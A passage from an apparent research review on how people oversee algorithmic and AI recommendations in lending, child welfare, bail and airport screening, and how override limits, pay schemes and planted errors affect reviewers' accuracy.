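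The gap was also wider around thresholds in the underwriting rules where conflicts of interest were more likely. Indarte (2021), discussing the paper at a conference, summarised this as people doing worst where the gains from manipulation were highest. The underwriters may have been able to judge these loans but had incentives to approve bad ones. A bank would need to change those incentives. A general limit on overrides would also stop underwriters from overriding when they had found a real problem.

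The experiment compared full automation with underwriters who worked from guidelines on how to weigh risk factors such as a borrower's income and credit score. The underwriters did not review the algorithm's recommendations. Even if their decisions were worse than the algorithm's on average, they might still have been able to catch some of its mistakes.

### Where lenders' judgement helped

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested that more directly in *Machine + Man*. They worked with a company that supplies credit scores to many lenders, who make new credit decisions every month. The company added a slider for adjusting the machine's score, and the researchers randomly assigned it to half of the lenders. The published version, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), is about trade credit, in which a supplier lets a business customer pay later.

 

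Sutherland (2021) reports in *Technology is changing lending* that after lenders departed from the recommended credit line, late payment fell by more and customers placed bigger orders. Costello and colleagues attribute these results to the lenders' discretion. Lenders could have reduced late payment just by offering less credit, but orders would then probably have fallen. Since both improved, the lenders seem to have moved credit towards customers who could use and repay it. The evidence is not perfect because, although the researchers randomised who got the slider, the lenders chose when to use it.

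Human judgement probably helps more with trade credit than with car loans. A supplier deals with the same customer every month and may hear that the customer has lost a contract before any credit score reflects it. Adjusting a credit line also leaves more evidence than refusing credit, because a customer whose line is halved still buys and pays, so the supplier can see whether the cut was a mistake.

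*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain why the two experiments differ. It examines a financial technology company that lends to small businesses, where an AI model makes a recommendation and a loan officer decides. Officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more *soft information*, meaning knowledge that is hard to put into a standard form, such as a convincing explanation for a lawsuit. They added less where their own interests conflicted with the company's. If the same pattern holds in the two experiments, car underwriters near a threshold they could exploit should do badly, and suppliers who know their customers should do well.

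In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University discusses a field experiment published as *The Power of Disagreement*. Loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. This counts against the assumption that more discretion always means more discrimination. It also suggests that lenders can lose accuracy by rewarding officers for agreeing with the AI, although the experiment did not test an agreement score.

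Underwriters may be most useful when conditions change. The OCC's 1997 bulletin gives an example in which a score of 200 once meant 60 good accounts for every bad one but now means only 30. The model still ranks people correctly, but the share of bad accounts at that score has risen from 1.6% to 3.2%. A borrower's quality can take 18 to 24 months to become clear, so the bank's reports may be slow to show the change. An underwriter who notices that local employers are closing could start refusing more applicants well before then, but a fixed limit on overrides would make those refusals look like poor performance.

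### Paying loan officers by volume

Paying loan officers by volume can weaken a lender's checks even without a limit on overrides. In *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2018) studied a controlled experiment in which a bank moved some loan officers from fixed salaries to pay based on loan volume. The bank wanted them to seek new business, and they did attract new applications. They made 31% more loans, and the loans were 15% larger. The default rate rose by 24%.

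The first and last figures together imply about 62% more defaulted loans. If the loans the officers would have made anyway defaulted at the old rate, the extra loans must have defaulted about twice as often. Whether the extra loans were still profitable depends on the bank's margins. With the invented figures used earlier, a bank whose ordinary loans default 3% of the time would profit from extra loans that default 6% of the time, but a bank whose ordinary loans default 6% of the time would lose money on extra loans that default 12% of the time.

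The approved loans looked no riskier on paper. Officers gave more weight to *hard information*, such as income and credit scores, and overlooked unfavourable soft information. The bank's estimated default model also stopped predicting which loans would go bad. Before the change, officers had apparently been screening out some applicants whose files looked fine but who raised other concerns.

A loan officer who refuses an applicant with a good score because of a worrying conversation is making a high-side override. If officers stop doing this because they earn more by approving loans, a bank that monitors overrides will see its override rate fall while its loans get worse.

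*Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014), the earlier version of the published paper, found that a larger share of loans made at the end of the month were poor. Officers may have relaxed their standards as a deadline approached. The estimated rise in defaults was 28% in this version and 24% in the published paper.

A bank might still choose this arrangement knowingly. Heider and Inderst (2012) show in a theoretical model that when competition for borrowers intensifies, a bank may do best to ignore soft information, approve loans on hard information alone, and pay loan officers as salespeople. Its lending standards fall, but new customers are now worth more to it than the officers' information about them. An organisation that does this should not also count those officers as a check on its model.

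In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) compared several pay schemes by asking experienced loan officers from Indian banks to judge real past applications whose outcomes the researchers knew. Some officers earned a bonus for every loan they approved, while others earned more for loans that performed and paid a penalty for defaults. Strong rewards for good outcomes led officers to examine applications more closely and make more profitable decisions. Officers on permissive schemes, such as the approval bonus, rated the same applications as less risky than officers paid for performance did. The bonus seems to have affected their assessment of the risk as well as their willingness to take it.

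Delaying the payment weakened the benefit. This is a problem for ordinary lending, where a bank may have to wait two years to find out whether an approval was good. Banks can avoid the wait by testing officers on old applications whose outcomes are known, much as radiologists are tested on old mammograms. However, officers may behave differently in a test than with a real customer.

### What to record with an override rate

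A sudden change in a bank's override rate is worth investigating, because the model, the applicants or the staff's incentives may have changed. The rate does not show which of these changed or whether the overrides were right.

The bank should report low-side and high-side overrides separately, since only low-side overrides lead to loans it can follow. For each low-side override, it should record the score, model version, predicted default risk and loan terms. It can then compare actual defaults with the number predicted for those applicants. Comparing them with defaults among ordinary borrowers, as in the earlier example, would make underwriters who had chosen well look bad.

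Underwriters should also record the reason and evidence for an override before anyone knows the outcome. A note such as "the missed payments date from a hospital stay, and the applicant supplied the bills" lets a second person check the decision immediately. Such notes also let the bank see whether underwriters accept the same explanation from different groups of applicants.

Individual underwriters' results are as noisy as radiologists'. If an underwriter makes 50 low-side overrides among applicants with a 14% predicted default risk and only 4 default, someone who chose applicants at random would do at least as well about 15% of the time. With 200 overrides and 16 defaults, that probability falls below 1%. Most banks would therefore learn more by pooling overrides made for the same reason than by ranking underwriters.

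High-side overrides need a different check, as do judges' decisions to detain people whom a risk score would release. A bank could ask a second underwriter to decide a sample of the refused applications without seeing the first decision. It could also check whether the applicants borrowed elsewhere and repaid, although the other lender's terms may have differed. The most direct test is to approve a small random sample of the applicants its underwriters wanted to refuse, with a cap on the size of each loan. The bank would lose money on some of these loans, but it would learn how often its underwriters had been right.

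## Child-welfare screeners and judges who overrule risk scores

Whether a limit on overrides helps or does harm depends on how many overrides are mistakes and how many correct the system's errors. Some of the best evidence on this comes from child-welfare agencies and courts, where researchers have compared people's decisions with corrected risk scores, hospital records and new arrests.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

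When someone in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports that a child may be suffering neglect, a screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016 the screener has seen a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Two statistical models use county records on the family to predict whether each child will be removed from home and whether someone will report the child again. The tool converts these predictions to a scale from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score for any child on the report. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", but a screener can still close it with a supervisor's approval.

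The county later discovered that a fault had replaced some of the models' inputs with zeros, so screeners had seen wrong scores on some reports, though most scores were right or nearly right. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the tool should have displayed and compared both sets of scores with the screeners' decisions on 11,802 reports where they had a choice.

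Screeners overrode 34% of all mandatory labels, and 43% of the wrong ones, by not sending an investigator. They did better when the tool understated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent an investigator on almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigations suggest these were good decisions. The county went on to provide services in more than half of the investigated cases with understated scores, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

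Nobody had told the screeners that the scores were wrong, but they had information from the call, could look up the family's correct history in the county's records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether screeners hired later would do as well. Their study also counts a score as wrong only if it differs from what the tool would have calculated with the right inputs. It therefore shows that screeners could work around faulty data, but not that they could spot children whom a properly working model misjudges.

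### Screeners, the score and race

*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared screeners who used the tool with a hypothetical rule that investigates every child it rates as high risk. The rule would have selected 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children for investigation, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. The screeners selected 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. The rule also selects more children overall, which could widen the gap by itself, but the relative difference was smaller with screeners too. Black children were 16% more likely than white children to be investigated under the screeners' decisions and 36% more likely under the rule.

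It is less clear whether the screeners or the rule was more accurate. In Stapleton and colleagues' original analysis, the rule was 4.5 points more accurate than the screeners. After the county supplied corrected data, the screeners were 2 points more accurate, and the researchers withdrew any firm conclusion about which was better. A manager could have used the first result to justify limiting overrides and the second to justify allowing them.

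*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared screeners' decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, which two of the researchers had helped develop. Beforehand, screeners were 11 points more likely to order an investigation when a report involved a Black child rather than a white child. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. It also roughly halved the racial gap in how often children were removed from home within three months. Together, the two studies suggest that screeners using the tool treated Black and white children more similarly than either screeners or the tool would have alone.

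However, screeners had little opportunity to improve. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that screeners never learned what happened to families after a recommendation, so they couldn't tell which of their overrides had been right.

### A trial with child-protection teams

In another American county, teams of about five social workers meet each morning to decide which reports to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial there covering 4,681 children. The teams could consult a risk score from 1 to 20 for randomly chosen families. The tool did not recommend a decision.

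Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score. The teams achieved this without investigating more children overall or more children with high scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the score helped them take in a family's history and focus on what had changed.

The teams would probably have gained little by following the score more closely. Grimon and Mills measured later harm with an index of hospital visits that often indicate maltreatment. Among children with the highest score whom the teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams lacked access to the score, but only 0.1 above when they had it. Teams with access were better at identifying which high-scoring children needed an investigation, so requiring them to investigate the rest would have produced many more investigations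 for a modest benefit.

Almost all the benefit came from complicated reports, the roughly one-quarter that took the team at least 15 minutes to decide. For these, access to the score reduced later harm by about 0.11 standard deviations. The difference in effect between slower and quicker decisions is only weakly significant, and Grimon and Mills did not control how long teams talked, so the extra time may not have caused the benefit. Even so, a target for handling time would put the most pressure on teams to shorten the discussions in which the score seems to have been most useful.

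### Sixty-two bail judges

Judges' overrides look much worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. A points-based algorithm rated each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended detention in about 16% of cases. The 62 judges released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing, overriding 18% of its recommendations overall.

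A judge can override the algorithm because they want to release more people than it does, or because they disagree about which people are risky. Angelova and colleagues wanted to measure only how well judges assess risk, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 85% of defendants, they calculated

(misconduct rate among the people the judge released) − (misconduct rate if the court had released the 85% with the lowest scores).

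Misconduct here means missing court or being arrested again. A positive result means that the judge chose worse than the algorithm would have.

The second rate is hard to measure because some of the 85% with the lowest scores were in jail, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. However, the court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Among defendants below a particular score, some judges released about 80% and others nearly everyone. The researchers plotted the misconduct rate of each judge's defendants against the judge's release rate, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100% to estimate how the whole group would have behaved. They repeated this for other scores.

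The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. The law required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but some might have cared more about violent crime than missed court dates. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent arrests or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

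The 10% figure has a standard error of about 6 points, so the true share of judges who beat the algorithm could be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, points out that 62 judges is a small sample. But the differences between judges do not seem to be just luck. After allowing for statistical noise, judges' performance in the first half of their cases correlated at 0.64 with their performance in the second half.

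### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues split the 62 judges into two groups to see what set the better ones apart. The better group contained every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so it probably included some who did not beat it. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often. Experience, political affiliation and having been a prosecutor did not distinguish the groups either, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

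The better and weaker judges used the information in the algorithm, such as criminal history and current charges, in much the same way, but they used other information differently. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people despite warning signs that court staff had noted and that did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and less on race.

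The weaker judges also reacted more to irrelevant events. After police arrested a defendant who was free awaiting trial for a serious violent crime committed during that time, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Misconduct did not fall noticeably after these events, so the extra caution appears to have achieved little.

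Some of the better group's advantage may have come from managing risk rather than predicting it. These judges set money bail less often and required supervision or addiction treatment more often. If the supervision or treatment prevented misconduct, a judge could outperform the algorithm without being better at telling who was dangerous.

### What a limit on overrides would do

Suppose ten reviewers each check 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of which are wrong, and each reviewer overrides 100 times. Nine of them are right in 30 of their overrides and wrong in 70, so each introduces 40 more errors than they correct. The tenth is right in 70 and wrong in 30, and so corrects 40 more errors than they introduce. In the table, reviewers who have to override less often cut their right and wrong overrides by the same percentage.

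| Policy | Net effect of the weaker reviewers | Net effect of the better reviewer | Accuracy over 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | −360 | +40 | 86.8% |
| At most 20 overrides each | −72 | +8 | 89.4% |
| Same limit, with a tenth weaker reviewer replacing the better one | −80 | – | 89.2% |
| No overrides | 0 | – | 90.0% |
| Only the better reviewer may override | 0 | +40 | 90.4% |

The limit raises accuracy by 2.6 points, mostly by preventing bad overrides. It also cuts the number of errors the better reviewer catches from 70 to 14. Even if that reviewer dropped only the most doubtful overrides and was right in all 20 that remained, they would miss 50 errors they would have caught without the limit.

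Suppose the nine weaker reviewers accept the limit, but the better one keeps overriding the system whenever the evidence calls for it and is dismissed. Accuracy is still 2.4 points higher than before the limit. A manager would reasonably conclude that the policy worked, and might never learn that the organisation dismissed the only reviewer whose overrides improved on the system.

The manager could not have spotted the problem from the number of overrides, because all ten reviewers started with the same number. Override counts can also differ for reasons unrelated to skill. If an algorithm recommends detaining 16 of 100 defendants, one judge might accept its ranking but detain only the six riskiest, while another might detain 16 people but replace five of the algorithm's choices with five others. Both would have overridden ten recommendations. The first judge is just more lenient than the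 algorithm, while the second could be much better or much worse than it at assessing risk, depending on the swaps.

The bail judges averaged about 610 cases each, but Angelova and colleagues say that most of their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to measure each judge's performance reliably. They conclude that no single policy on human oversight will suit every setting, because a policy's effect depends on how good the people doing the overseeing are.

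### A judge who did better than the score

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced nearly the opposite result. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 1,900 cases in which the judge was randomly shown or not shown a risk score and its recommendation. According to Grimon and Mills, the trial evaluated only one judge. Seeing the recommendations reduced the share of cases in which the judge departed from them from 30% to about 25%, but did not make the decisions more accurate. Following the recommendations automatically would have produced more mistakes than letting the judge decide without them, largely by demanding cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble.

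The judge may have been unusually good, but the two studies also measured different things. Angelova and colleagues compared judges and the algorithm at the same release rate. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the unaided judge imposed it in 25%. A tool that ranks defendants well but sets the cut-off for cash bail in the wrong place would do well in Angelova and colleagues' comparison but badly in the Dane County one. Overrides could then be useful even if the judge ranked defendants no better than the tool, although moving the cut-off might be a simpler fix.

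The scores in these field studies come from fairly simple statistical models. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how a large language model would do in place of the judge, and found that it did worse too. Language models have improved a great deal since that 2024 analysis, so it is weak evidence of how a current one would perform. It also doesn't show whether a judge would catch the model's mistakes. In Allegheny County, screeners could compare the score with the original records. If a language model summarised those records, a hurried screener might read only the summary and miss anything it left out.

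### Agreement under pressure

Pressure can make judges agree with an algorithm more often without improving their decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct rates changed little.

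A recommendation may also protect a judge from blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. Albright suggests that judges may worry less about releasing someone who later offends if the algorithm recommended release. If so, judges, like radiologists who fear a lawsuit, have a reason to agree with the algorithm whether or not it is right.

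Concern about appearances can also make people rely on AI less. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment on workers' image concerns, people gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and then gave a final answer. The treatment reduced their reliance on the AI. To match the treated group's reliance, the researcher had to randomly overrule 14% of the recommendations that the comparison group had accepted. Override rates can therefore rise or fall because of how workers think their choices will look to others.

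### Profiling in Polish job centres

In Poland, the rules discouraged overrides. From 2014 to 2019, job centres used a computer-based interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Front-line staff entered the answers, and the system scored each answer from 0 to 8 points, according to GISWatch, a publication on technology and human rights. The Berlin research institute HIIG reports that 2% of people received the first profile, 65% the second and 33% the third.

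HIIG also says the rules made it difficult to change someone's category. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, points out that unemployed people could not appeal either. The digital rights group Fundacja Panoptykon recommended giving them a right to appeal, drawing on statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people.

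Under such rules, a low override rate would not show that the profiles were accurate or that clerks agreed with them. A clerk who expected an unfair result could also have entered different answers to get another profile, and nobody would have recorded an override. In Allegheny County, by contrast, screeners closed about a third of the reports labelled mandatory, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so.

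## Evaluating reviewers by the errors they catch

Insurers, moderation contractors and job centres could count overrides, but they rarely knew how many errors their reviewers had missed. American airports can measure this because they plant some of the errors.

### Fictional guns in real luggage

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers and bags at nearly 440 American airports. Like people reviewing an accurate AI system, its screeners spend nearly all their time on things that are fine. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) describes software that tests screeners by projecting pictures of guns and explosives into the X-ray images of real luggage. The screener should notice the item and call for a bag search. In a second kind of test, role players try to carry prohibited items through a checkpoint.

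Fortune (2015) reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security got weapons or fake explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off a metal detector, but the officers who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back. The department's inspector general, Roth (2015), said the tests covered the whole checkpoint and exposed failures in technology and procedure as well as human error. The screeners' own catch rate may therefore have been higher than 3 in 70.

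Peter Neffenger, who took over TSA that July, told senators in *Statement of Peter Neffenger* (2015) that screeners had repeatedly shown in annual tests that they had the knowledge and skill to do the job. He mainly blamed leadership, the working environment and the design of the system, which had produced "a disproportionate focus on efficiency and speed". TSA had judged its leaders partly on waiting times, which created pressure to clear passengers quickly, at the risk of not properly investigating alarms, and to send people through expedited lanes they had never enrolled in. In later testimony, Neffenger repeated that this focus had strongly influenced officers' performance.

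Neffenger's criticism of his own agency's speed metrics was unusually direct for an agency head, but he was explaining failures that predated him and asking for more staff. He did not compare airports under more pressure over queues with those under less, or say whether careful screeners had left.

TSA retrained nearly all its screeners, ran more tests and told staff the results on the same day. It also rewrote the scorecard for airport leaders to include measures of security, while keeping some of the efficiency data. By June 2016, Neffenger reported "marked improvement" but gave no figures (*Statement of Peter Neffenger*, 2016). He acknowledged that some of the changes had slowed the checkpoints and that the resulting crowds were also a security risk. TSA got permission to move $34 million in its budget to pay for overtime and 768 new officers, which added about a million hours of screening.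 GAO reported that the inspector general's covert tests in 2017 again found deficiencies in screeners' performance.

TSA also made poor use of its planted errors. GAO found that in every year from 2009 to 2014, some airports' results from the X-ray software were missing, partly because the machines could not upload them automatically. TSA had not analysed the rest nationally. In 2015 TSA concluded that one of its covert testing programmes was unreliable and had probably made screeners look better than they were.

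### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

One reason is that people stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything. Another is that they want more evidence before they say they have found something, which is often appropriate when they are checking a very accurate system.

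Signal detection theory shows how large the second effect can be. The careful reviewer in the invented thousand cases had a sensitivity of about 2.6. A reviewer with that sensitivity who treats missed errors and false overrides as equally harmful, and always uses the best criterion, would catch 90% of errors if half the outputs were wrong, 42% if 2% were wrong, and only 9% if 0.1% were wrong. If a missed error did ten times as much harm as a false override, the best criterion would raise the catch rate at 2% to about 75%. An employer who wants reviewers to catch rare errors therefore has to tell them how much worse a miss is than a false override, and accept more false overrides.

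Planting errors also changes the best catch rate. If an employer adds 10 planted errors to 1,000 outputs that contain one real error, about 1.1% of what the reviewer sees is wrong. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best catch rate for the same reviewer rises from 9% to about 33%. Planted errors can make reviewers more alert to real ones, but the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues.

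### What it costs to keep someone looking

Reviewers also have less financial incentive to look for errors when errors are rare. In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), Bastani and Cachon showed that motivating someone to check an AI system becomes more expensive as the system becomes more reliable.

Suppose checking a case properly costs the reviewer effort worth c, the AI is wrong with probability p, and a proper check catches an error with probability q. The employer pays a bonus b whenever the final output is correct. A reviewer who approves without looking earns the bonus with probability 1 − p. Checking raises that probability to 1 − p + pq, so it raises the expected bonus by only b × pq. The reviewer will check only if that is worth at least c, which means

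b ≥ c/(pq).

With c = $1 and q = 0.7, the bonus must be at least $71 per case when the AI errs 2% of the time and $1,429 when it errs 0.1% of the time. The employer pays this on almost every case, because almost every output is correct anyway. At the 2% error rate, the employer pays about $5,100 in bonuses for each error the reviewer catches, although the effort behind each catch is worth only $71.

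Fining the reviewer $1,429 for each missed error would create the same incentive much more cheaply, but few people would accept a job on those terms. An employer could also pay only for confirmed corrections. At an error rate of 0.1%, the reward would still have to be $1,429, but the reviewer would earn it about once in 1,429 cases, so the average cost would be $1 per case. A reviewer who handled 1,000 cases a week would earn nothing in about half of weeks, and the employer would have to confirm every override.

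According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a firm might respond by leaving the AI unchecked, or even by choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. In its summary of the research, the Initiative recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because reviewers can then concentrate on the tasks where it is weak.

The calculation assumes that reviewers know how often the AI is wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) shows in a model that people who overrate an AI system reduce their effort too much, so a more capable system can lead to worse results overall.

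This analysis assumes that reviewers check carefully only when they are rewarded for it. Many nurses, radiologists and underwriters do so out of professional pride, and Bastani and Cachon's formula does not describe them. It better describes what happens to a conscientious reviewer whose employer rewards speed, since each careful check then puts the reviewer at a disadvantage and almost never makes a visible difference.

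### Paying for planted errors

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show that under any bonus based only on the accuracy of the final output, keeping a reviewer attentive costs more as AI errors become rarer. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the cost grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate. For more elaborate schemes, and reviewers who don't mind risk, they prove that it grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 2% to 0.1%, the first minimum becomes 20 times as large and the second about 1.8 times as large. A well-designed contract might therefore limit the increase considerably.

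Spot checks of ordinary cases don't help, because the AI got most of those right and a reviewer who copied it will pass. Agreement with other reviewers has the same weakness. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead:

1. For each case, the employer uses a random draw to decide whether to plant an error. It does so with probability ρ, by replacing the AI's output with one it knows to be wrong.
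2. The employer tells the reviewer the value of ρ and the size of the bonus, but not which cases contain planted errors.
3. The reviewer decides how hard to look at each case.
4. If the reviewer corrects a planted error, the employer pays the bonus b. Ordinary cases earn only the basic rate.

Looking now raises the reviewer's expected bonus by b × ρq, so the bonus has to be at least c/(ρq), which does not depend on the AI's error rate p. With the earlier figures and an error planted in 5% of cases, the minimum bonus is $28.57. In 1,000 cases there are 50 planted errors, and the reviewer catches about 35 of them. The employer therefore pays about $1,000, or $1 per case, whether the AI errs 2% of the time or 0.1%.

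In the full model the reviewer can choose any level of effort e, with a catch rate of q(e) and a cost of c(e). A reviewer who doesn't mind risk keeps looking until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in:

ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e),

where q′ and c′ are the extra catch rate and extra cost from a little more effort. In the simplest version, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, which gives e = ρb. The employer can then double the effort either by doubling the bonus or by planting twice as many errors. Planting more uses up reviewers' time on cases that need no decision, while a larger bonus makes their income more erratic.

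Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on survey and protein data. Estimating a statistic with a given precision cost roughly 70–80% less than with the alternatives. But the annotators were simulated and responded to money as assumed in the model. In another test, the scheme still did better than the alternatives when annotators responded to money only 25–75% as strongly as the employer expected. Neither test shows how real reviewers would behave.

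### An experiment with real people

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, did test bonuses on people, though not with planted errors. They start from a simple model of when someone will accept an AI's answer. If working out the answer costs effort λ, and the difference between a right and a wrong answer is worth γ + β, a rational person accepts the AI's answer whenever

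AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − λ/(γ + β).

If avoiding the effort of working out an answer is worth 1p to people, and a right answer is worth 10p more than a wrong one, they will accept the answer of an AI that is up to ten percentage points less accurate than they are. They can therefore rely on an AI too much even when they know exactly how accurate it is.

The researchers gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs. Each person saw the AI's answer and a rough indication of its confidence, then either accepted the answer or worked it out alone. One group of 60 earned 6p for every right answer. The second earned 3p, plus 3p if they had worked it out themselves. The third earned 3p, plus 6p if they had worked it out themselves on an image where the AI was unsure. The last row of the table shows accuracy multiplied by the number of images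 completed.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without working it out | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on images where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Right answers per person, approximately | 16.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |

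Both bonuses made people far less likely to accept the AI's answer, but some people chose to work out the image themselves only to collect the money, then submitted the AI's answer. When people chose to answer alone, they submitted the AI's answer 45% of the time in the group with a bonus on every image, 32% with the targeted bonus and 17% without a bonus. They could have reached the same answer honestly, but several said they had chosen to answer alone just for the bonus.

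The targeted bonus seems to have directed effort to the right images, but the evidence that it improved accuracy is weaker than it looks. Holstein and colleagues report that the overall gain of one percentage point is highly significant. But that gain is only 0.09 standard deviations, a difference that chance could ordinarily easily produce between two groups of 60 people. Their weighting seems to have made the sample count as much larger than it was. For the same reason, even the 7-point gain on images where people tend to beat the AI is uncertain.

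People with the targeted bonus also completed fewer images and so gave fewer right answers in their five minutes. A manager counting output would have preferred the bonus that people gamed most. A bonus tied to the AI's confidence also gives reviewers no reason to look for errors the AI is sure about, though planted errors can cover those.

### A scorecard for reviewers

An employer who wants to know whether its reviewers catch errors needs several measures, because each can mislead on its own.

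| What to measure | Where the figure comes from | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Planted errors, sorted by type and seriousness | Train reviewers and, with enough data, compare them |
| False overrides | Second review of overrides | Find reviewers who flag too much, and faults in the rules |
| Real errors missed | Second review of a random sample of approvals | Estimate how many errors the whole team lets through |
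| Time per case | Work records | Check whether the workload leaves time for a proper review |

The second reviewer should not see the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision, and should receive approvals and overrides mixed together. If an employer re-examines only the overrides, a reviewer can escape scrutiny by approving everything.

An employer can learn little about any one reviewer by rechecking a sample of approvals, and needs planted errors to compare individuals. The careful reviewer in the thousand cases missed 6 errors among about 966 approvals, and the quick one missed 18 among 996. A random sample of 100 approvals would contain, on average, 0.6 missed errors for the careful reviewer and 1.8 for the quick one. If the employer sampled 100 approvals from each person on a team of 20, the average total would be 12 missed errors for a careful team and 36 for a quick one,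 a difference large enough to see.

Evaluating reviewers by the errors they catch also requires many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 70% of n planted errors, the standard error of that rate is √(0.7 × 0.3/n).

| Planted errors | Standard error | 95% interval around a measured 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 points | 52% to 83% |
| 100 | 5 points | 60% to 78% |

If one reviewer has a true catch rate of 55% and another has a true rate of 70%, the weaker reviewer will score at least as well as the stronger one in about 14% of tests with 30 planted errors each. With 100 planted errors each, that falls to under 2%. At six minutes a case, with errors planted in 1% of cases, a reviewer needs about 1,000 hours to see 100 of them. Planting errors in 5% of cases reduces that to 200 hours.

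Until an employer has that much data, it can use individual results for feedback, but Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that it should not base much pay on them. Yin and colleagues' bonus only partly answers this objection, since a reviewer's income would still depend on which planted errors they happened to receive.

The scorecard should include review time so that it also checks whether the employer gives reviewers enough time. If reviewers catch 70% of planted errors at six minutes a case and 40% at three, an employer who allots three minutes is choosing to miss more errors. If a reviewer's time per case falls while their catch rate holds steady, they have probably become better at the job, and a manager has no reason to slow them down.

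Reviewers also need to know what their corrections achieve. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. Better software made the work more interesting and helped them share what they found, but they still could not tell whether their comments had any effect. The university had used their feedback to update the assistant only once. Telling reviewers promptly which planted errors they caught and missed gives them some of the feedback that ordinary cases don't provide.

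### How planted errors can mislead

Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests. TSA's undercover testers have to keep inventing harder tests because officers begin to spot the old methods, according to TSA's *Covert Testing*. Suppose reviewers recognise half the planted errors immediately and catch 70% of the rest. Their measured catch rate is 85%, although they catch only 70% of the errors that don't look like tests. Their incentive to look for those errors also weakens. If errors are planted in 5% of cases, a case that doesn't look like a test has only about a 2.6% chance of being one, so the $28.57 bonus would have to roughly double to keep the incentive the same.

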